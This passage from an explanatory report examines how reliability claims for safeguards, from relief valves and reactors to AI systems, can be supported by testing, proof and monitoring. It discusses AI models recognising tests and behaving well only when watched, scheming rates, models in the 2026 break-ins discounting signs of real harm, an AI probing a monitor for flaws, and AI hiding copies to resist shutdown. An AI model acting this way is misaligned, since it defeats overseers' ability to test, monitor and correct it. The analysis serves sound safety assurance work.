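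The less well-supported number is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which can't be worked out from the report. For colliders, 1 in 1,000 may be far too high, because a mistake in a proof that they are safe is not evidence that they are dangerous. It may be too low for a kind of machine that has failed before. The estimate of 1 in 100 billion for the Therac-25, for example, left out the programming errors that killed patients.

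Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly every alternative is higher. They also say that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million, and the possible flaws then add one in a billion to the risk. As with duplicate relief valves, this works only if the two are independent. If the arguments share a tenth of their flaws, the risk rises to about one in 10 million.

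### How aviation became reliable without proof

Airliners have turned out to be about as safe as calculated, although nobody could show in advance that they would be as safe as regulators required. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the calculations are not the reason for this safety record.

A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. Downer cites a study of engineers who tested American ballistic missiles and privately doubted how far the results would apply to a real launch. Such doubts are acceptable in most engineering, but not in claims of ultra-high reliability, which amount to claims of near certainty.

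In Downer's account, aviation instead has long experience with designs that change slowly. Manufacturers build large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, investigate what goes wrong and correct it, and carry most of the design over to the next model. The old model's record is therefore some evidence of the new one's reliability.

Even this experience does not confirm the strictest numbers. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, 1,000 aircraft fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. If a particular system never failed in that time, the rule of three would support a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 33 million per hour, which is 30 times higher than one in a billion. The record is much better evidence about the accident rate of airliners as a whole than about the failure rate of any single system.

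Reactors are too few and too varied to learn from in this way. Even 400 identical reactors would have to run for 75 years without core damage to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Supporting the Dutch limit of one in a million would take 7,500 years. Nuclear regulators do learn from near-accidents, an advantage that Downer's comparison may understate. But the risk assigned to each near-accident comes from a model, so near-accidents can't independently confirm the model.

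Learning from crashes also means that some must happen first. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, supposedly a modest update of a familiar design, only after its second crash. A good safety record can also lapse. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer finds it ominous that a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error could blow a panel out of an airliner in flight. Aviation can absorb such failures because each does limited damage and the industry survives to correct the cause. An accidental nuclear explosion, or an AI disaster from which people could not recover, would leave much less opportunity to learn, or none.

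### Statistical certification of AI

AI systems have an advantage over reactors in their volume of use. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would need only about seven hours to collect the three million failure-free requests needed to support a claim of one failure in a million. Developers could therefore demonstrate quite high reliability for errors that people can recognise and tolerate, as long as the model and the mix of requests stay the same.

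Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose basing regulation on this kind of evidence. A regulator would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, which the main AI laws leave out, and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then sample from that range and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, which doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings.

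One method of estimating a neural network's failure probability adds random disturbances, such as glare, to a picture and records the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these scores and reads the failure probability from the tail. The example given is a car's emergency braking system, with a target of one failure in a billion. The method can estimate failures rarer than any observed, but only by extrapolating, the weakness Butler and Finelli found in bug counts. In one comparison, the estimates for small networks were within 1% of exact calculations, but this is little evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

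Levy and Perl limit the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a very general and conservative bound. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Counting failure-free trials directly would require 4.6 billion trials. A simulator could run that many, but somebody would have to show that the simulated streets were realistic.

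The example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl acknowledge the method's limits. A certificate lapses when the developer materially updates the model or when conditions move outside the tested range. Random sampling can miss a rare but catastrophic fault. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, and its assumption of a normal distribution often fails for language models.

General-purpose models raise a more basic difficulty. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can evaluate the risk of a model without defined operating conditions, because it has too many possible uses. There is no agreed population of uses to sample from. A company that restricts a model to sorting insurance claims can test it on a representative set of claims, but it has no equivalent test if it offers the same model for any purpose.

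### Agent benchmarks and safety cases

Current tests of AI agents are very small by these standards. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They found only small gains in reliability over 24 months. If an agent had no serious violations in its 130 customer-service runs, the rule of three would put its violation rate below 2.3%. That limit would be higher if repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

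The scoring is also uncertain. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 customer-service tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues left those out. They also relied on a language model to spot violations. They did not test resistance to attack or whether an agent has the right goals, so an agent could score well while consistently pursuing the wrong ones. The results are useful for comparing agents and finding weaknesses, but they can't support a claim about rare disasters.

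Developers can combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly arguments made at the point of release that nobody has found dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, engineers begin the argument during design and continue it until the product is retired. Without that history, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

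A good safety case is useful because it makes its assumptions easier to challenge, but it does not create evidence, and the arithmetic of Ord and colleagues applies to it too. If 1 in 10 AI safety cases has a serious flaw, and a flawed one hides a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000, even if the stated figure is lower. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a record of how often such cases turn out to be wrong. Measured results are also far from extreme reliability. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a rate just under 1% is still thousands of times higher than one in a million.

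### Systems that recognise a test

A relief valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model may be able to tell the difference. If it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the rest provide evidence about real use, and the number of failure-free tests rises to

n ≈ 3 / (p(1 − r)).

A model that recognises nine tests in ten needs ten times as many tests as one that recognises none. If it recognises every test, no number is enough, and developers have no dependable way to measure how often a model recognises tests. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's models discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems, so their behaviour in that exercise may be a poor guide to how they act when they know that the consequences are real.

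Developers can make tests harder to recognise, or they can watch the model in real use, where there is no test to recognise. Real use exposes people to the risk before it produces any evidence, so a careful developer would extend it gradually. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has about a 1% chance of failing before its total running time grows by 1%. Gradual release is sensible for a product whose failures people can survive and correct. If a failure would be a catastrophe, a 1% chance at each step is far too high, and a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances may show no sign of it during the earlier steps.

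## Whether a perfect safeguard is possible

Engineers who can't run a safeguard for long enough to measure a tiny failure rate can instead argue that it has no fault that would ever make it fail. Reliability theorists call a safeguard "perfect" if it has no such fault. Some very simple devices and programs may be perfect in this sense, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

### Four meanings of perfection

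People who call a safeguard perfect may mean that it never fails, that it matches its specification, that its specification covers every hazard, or that the hazard is absent. A relief valve that releases toxic gas over a walkway can match its specification, but then the specification is incomplete. If the process can't produce enough pressure to burst the vessel, the vessel won't burst even if the valve is broken.

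| Safeguard | Can it never fail? | Can it match its specification? | Can its specification cover every hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | No, because it wears out, though its design may have no faults | Yes, while it is in good condition | Plausibly, for one well-understood hazard |
| Small program | Yes, while the computer works | Yes, and a proof can show it | Plausibly, for one simple function |
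| Operator | No | For routine tasks, most of the time | No, but a person can respond to a hazard that nobody foresaw |
| Regulator | No | Only roughly, since laws leave room for judgement | No, but a regulator can revise its rules |

Whether a hazard exists depends on the plant, not on how well the safeguard works. Designers can remove a hazard by changing the process, and a regulator can remove it by banning the activity if everyone obeys the ban.

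### Failure rates and evidence of perfection

In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) contrast two ways of arguing that critical software is good enough. One is to test it under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. The other is to gather evidence from reviews, inspections and proofs that it has no dangerous faults. They found that people who build life-critical software mostly think in the second way, although safety assessors ask for failure rates.

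A single formula connects the two. If P is the probability that a program is perfect, and θ is its chance of failing on each demand if it is not, then its chance of getting through T demands without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)^T.

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but P stays the same. The table uses Bertolino and Strigini's examples, and its middle columns assume that the program is certain to be imperfect.

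| System | Demands over its life | No failures, if it fails 1 time in 1,000 | No failures, if it fails 1 time in 10 million | No failures, if it is 90% likely to be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of one reactor, 30 years | 60 | 94% | Over 99.99% | At least 90% |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners for 30 years | 3.6 million | Almost 0 | 70% | At least 90% |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | At least 90% |

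Tests showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 are enough for the reactor. Even a rate of 1 in a billion would leave a 95% chance of at least one failure among the cars, so only evidence of perfection could justify expecting none.

Evidence that a program is perfect is hard to get. Bertolino and Strigini think a 90% probability of perfection is plausible for a program that does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a limit. They also think it is plausible if the claim covers only one kind of failure and a proof rules that failure out. Ideally, an assessor would know how many similar programs from the same developers had turned out fault-free, but in 1998 nobody was collecting such figures.

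A high probability that a program is perfect also does not show how bad the program is if it turns out to be imperfect. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. Testing is therefore still worthwhile when the main argument is that a program is perfect.

### One ordinary channel and one that may be perfect

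*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) combines two kinds of evidence about a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Channel A is so complex that engineers assume it has faults and test it to estimate its probability of failure on demand (PFD), p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and its probability of non-perfection, p_B, is the chance that it contains a fault that could make it fail. The idea came from Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

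The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

The two sides are equal only if an imperfect B fails every time A does, which is a very pessimistic assumption. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, while A's failure depends on the particular demand. For someone who already knows p_A and p_B, seeing A fail on one demand gives no further information about B. The two events are then independent, so

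P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels can't simply be multiplied to get the probability that both fail, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs.

If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure on demand is at most one in a million. This figure averages two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the system fails as often as once in 10,000 demands. The chance of at least one failure in a million demands is therefore no more than 1%, compared with 63% for a system that fails on average once in a million demands.

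The bound covers only design faults, so hardware failures add to it. It holds only if the channels share almost no equipment and engineers have correctly identified which failures are dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby say that if the final checks find a fault in channel B, engineers must replace the whole channel, because they can't fix the fault and still claim that the channel is perfect.

### Doubts that affect both channels

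Nobody knows exactly how often A fails (p_A) or how likely B is to be imperfect (p_B), and an assessor who is wrong about one may be wrong about the other for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designers misunderstood what the system has to do. If they did, A fails 1 time in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, both figures are negligible. On average, p_A is still 1 in 10,000 and p_B is still 1 in 100. But the average of their product is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000,000 found earlier by multiplying the two averages.

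Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for anything that could undermine both channels:

PFD ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With this allowance, the PFD in the example is 1.1 in 100,000. C accounts for 91% of that figure, so better evidence that B is perfect would hardly lower it.

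Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a bound that makes no assumption about how the doubts are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, if an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's PFD is below 1 in 100 million. The remaining 15% doubt includes the possibility that the PFD is much higher.

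Another difficulty is that a long run of successful tests may not make perfection any more likely, because a program with a tiny failure rate would pass the same tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a PFD below some small number ε. A reactor that faces 100 demands in 50 years has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure if ε is 1 in 10,000. If p_B is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

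PFD ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

In the example, the PFD is 1 in 10,000 when ε is 1 in 10,000, which is no better than A alone, and 1.1 in a million when ε is 1 in 10 million. So a channel reliable enough to last the reactor's lifetime without failing may still be too unreliable to support a much stronger claim about the pair.

### False shutdowns and the A340

A second channel also causes extra false shutdowns, because either channel can stop the plant by itself. Suppose a reactor needs one emergency shutdown a year and a failed shutdown would cost $10 billion. Adding the second channel lowers the probability of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 100,000, which saves $890,000 a year on average. If a false shutdown costs $1 million, the second channel is worth having only if it causes fewer than nine false shutdowns per decade.

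Designers can disable a safeguard by trying to prevent false alarms. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had kept the active fuel computer's correct commands from reaching the pumps. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. The specification gave the wrong test for whether a fuel computer was healthy, so proving that the software matched the specification would not have revealed the problem.

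### What formal proof establishes

A formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits, including inputs that nobody has tested. A small program checks each step of the proof.

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, an operating system kernel, did what its specification required. A kernel is the central program of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler translated the code correctly and that the processor worked as documented. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions. The assumption about the processor can fail in practice. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for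 the kernel. A proof that assumes the processor works as documented can't detect such a flaw.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in their compiled form. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody could read that much, but people only need to read the much shorter statement of what Claude proved and trust the program that checks the proofs.

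For most of the libraries, Claude's proofs show only that a program finishes without crashing or misusing memory, so it could still give a wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover particular ways of calling the libraries, inputs under 64 MB and a simplified model of the computer. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026), Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code matches its published standard. OpenNET adds that the project found hundreds of bugs in libraries that had already been through extensive automated testing.

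*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about the compiled machine code of an entire program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. Such a proof still depends on the processor working correctly, but not on the compiler.

Even with a correct proof, the probability that a channel has a fault is not zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple channel that engineers have checked very thoroughly. These are expert judgements, because there is still too little experience to measure how often such channels have faults.

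### Removing the hazard

Engineers can avoid relying on a safeguard by removing the hazard. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz called this inherent safety and summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak". A plant can store less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or run the process at a lower pressure.

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration system, a gas scrubber and a flare to contain or destroy the gas, but the refrigeration and the flare were out of service and the scrubber could not handle the release. The plant used the chemical as an ingredient in a later step, so it could have made small amounts as needed. A plant holding only a few kilograms could not have caused the disaster, however badly its owners maintained the safeguards.

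Removing one hazard can introduce another. Early refrigerators used toxic gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer.

The most complete form of inherent safety is not to build the technology, since a reactor that was never built can't melt down. But if others can build it, the hazard is absent only if they refrain too, and that depends on agreements and inspectors, which can also fail.

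### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in some technologies. The parts of these technologies interact in so many ways that small failures combine unexpectedly, and they are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before people understand it. Perrow thought the remedies conflict, because people on the spot must be free to improvise when failures combine unexpectedly, but tightly linked parts require strict central control. Extra safeguards also add parts that can interact. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keeping aviation and chemical plants and making them safer.

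A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful view, known as high-reliability theory. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backup staff and equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor who sees a problem can halt a landing.

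Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High-reliability theory should have done well, because the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. But Sagan found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone had been running a test tape of an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

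Sagan also found safeguards that created new dangers. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if its bombs had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that someone or something caught every one of these errors in time. The record can't show which theory is right, because the absence of an accidental nuclear war since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949 rules out only a yearly chance above about 4%, at 95% confidence. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents happen. Neither theory holds that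 an organisation can be perfect, but they disagree about whether a good one can keep its errors from combining into a disaster.

### Yampolskiy and perfect control of AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI would need perfect control for ever. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and in interviews, he reasons that a superintelligent system could do unlimited damage, would make an enormous number of decisions and would keep changing, so even a tiny chance of a fatal error would add up to near certainty. Since nobody can write or verify software that never fails, he concludes that people should not build such a system, and he compares a safe one to a perpetual motion machine.

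If the yearly risk of disaster stays constant, disaster becomes almost certain eventually. With a 1 in 1,000 risk each year, the chance of avoiding disaster is 37% over 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. But if the risk started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 1.5%. Bertolino and Strigini's formula also accounts for the chance that a control method is perfect. If that chance is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the method never fails.

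Surviving indefinitely requires either a risk that keeps falling or strong evidence, though not certainty, that control is perfect. Nobody has shown that either is achievable for superintelligence, and the risk might even rise if each new system is harder to understand than the last.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) supports the premise about verification with a theorem. According to the theorem, no universal procedure for certifying the safety of highly capable AI systems can at once avoid all mistakes, recognise every safe system and run fast enough to use. The paper credits Yampolskiy with the term "unverifiability".

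Developers could give up the second requirement. A verifier that rejects many safe systems is still useful if developers build only the ones it accepts. Similarly, no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but a programmer can easily write a program that stops after ten steps.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that as AI becomes more capable, checking it for errors becomes harder, and people will tolerate fewer errors because it can do more damage. The paper presents five "pillars of impossibility", which concern finding a safe system, checking it, learning safety from data, storing the rules of safe behaviour, and training for capability without making the system less safe.

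The theorem about checking starts with a logical formula that has m yes-or-no variables. Yao builds an AI system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. This system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of its variables' values. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in which a single counterexample proves the answer is "no".

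The theorem does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Yao's paper never mentions. The hypothesis says that the number of steps needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. A coNP-complete problem stays coNP-complete however fast the best algorithm for it is. Yao also says that a check could take longer than the age of the universe, but this doesn't follow from coNP-completeness alone. It requires a further assumption about running times. Even the weaker claim that no fast algorithm exists depends on P ≠ NP, which remained unproved in early December 2026.

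The refutation doesn't make checking any easier in practice. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the exponent is still about 270,000. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

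Another of Yao's theorems does depend on the related assumption that breaking certain cryptographic functions takes exponential time. Yao uses such a function to hide a system's dangerous behaviour from a verifier. But the system behaves dangerously on about half of all inputs, so a tester who tried 20 random inputs would miss the danger only about one time in a million.

The theorem about checking is also limited, because Yao proves it only for tolerated error rates below 1 in 2^m, where 2^m is the number of possible inputs. If people tolerate one error in a billion inputs, the theorem applies only when m is 29 or less. The 32-core machine in Ashmore's example could try all of those inputs, at most 537 million, in about 15 hours. For a larger m, three billion random tests without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Yao says that this tolerance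 falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but the theorem implies that it falls outside that region once m exceeds 29.

Yao's best answer is that random tests are not enough, because a capable system or an attacker may search for the one input that causes a disaster. That is a good reason to want a proof covering every input, but it doesn't show that no useful system can have one. The theorem shows that some systems are hard to check, but a developer can choose a design that is easy to check, as the seL4 team did. Yao accepts this as one way forward, though it would make the AI less capable.

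*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) draws a similar lesson from another hardness result and recommends combining limited verification with outside oversight. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but objects that solving them gives no general guarantee. The objection is fair, since nobody has written a specification of "harm" precise enough to prove anything about a general-purpose model.

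Yao's argument that safe systems are almost impossible to find has a more basic flaw. Yao claims that safe settings of a neural network's parameters have "measure zero", which means that a random choice would have no chance of hitting one. The proof assumes that a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe. But if a network is safe by some margin, a small enough change leaves it safe, so it is surrounded by a region of safe settings. In Yao's own experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

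A developer could also leave the AI unverified and put a simple, verified monitor around it, as in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel system. For example, the monitor could block every network connection not on a short list. Their bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the AI does something dangerous, so the bound still holds if the AI looks for flaws in the monitor, provided the AI can't alter it. The approach works only for hazards that a simple rule can describe. A list of permitted connections won't stop an AI from persuading someone on a permitted connection to do something harmful.

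### When errors are recoverable

People who expect AI to become safe as aviation did, by surviving failures and correcting their causes, argue that its safeguards don't need to be perfect. The yearly rate of disasters is e × u, where e is the number of serious errors a year and u is the chance that any one of them is unrecoverable. With 1,000 serious errors a year and a 1 in 10 million chance that each is unrecoverable, the rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit for the tolerable risk of death to an individual member of the public.

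It is hard to show that u is so small. If people recover from all 1,000 errors in the first year, the rule of three supports only the claim that u is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to three disasters a year. A record of small, recoverable errors is also weak evidence about u if the unrecoverable ones have different causes.

Recovering from an error takes time and working controls. Recovery fails if the damage becomes permanent before anyone notices, as it could if an engineered pathogen had already spread, or if the error removes people's ability to correct it. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, even though those models were not trying to stay hidden. If an AI system could hide copies of itself and resist shutdown, people might lose the ability to correct errors after the first serious one.
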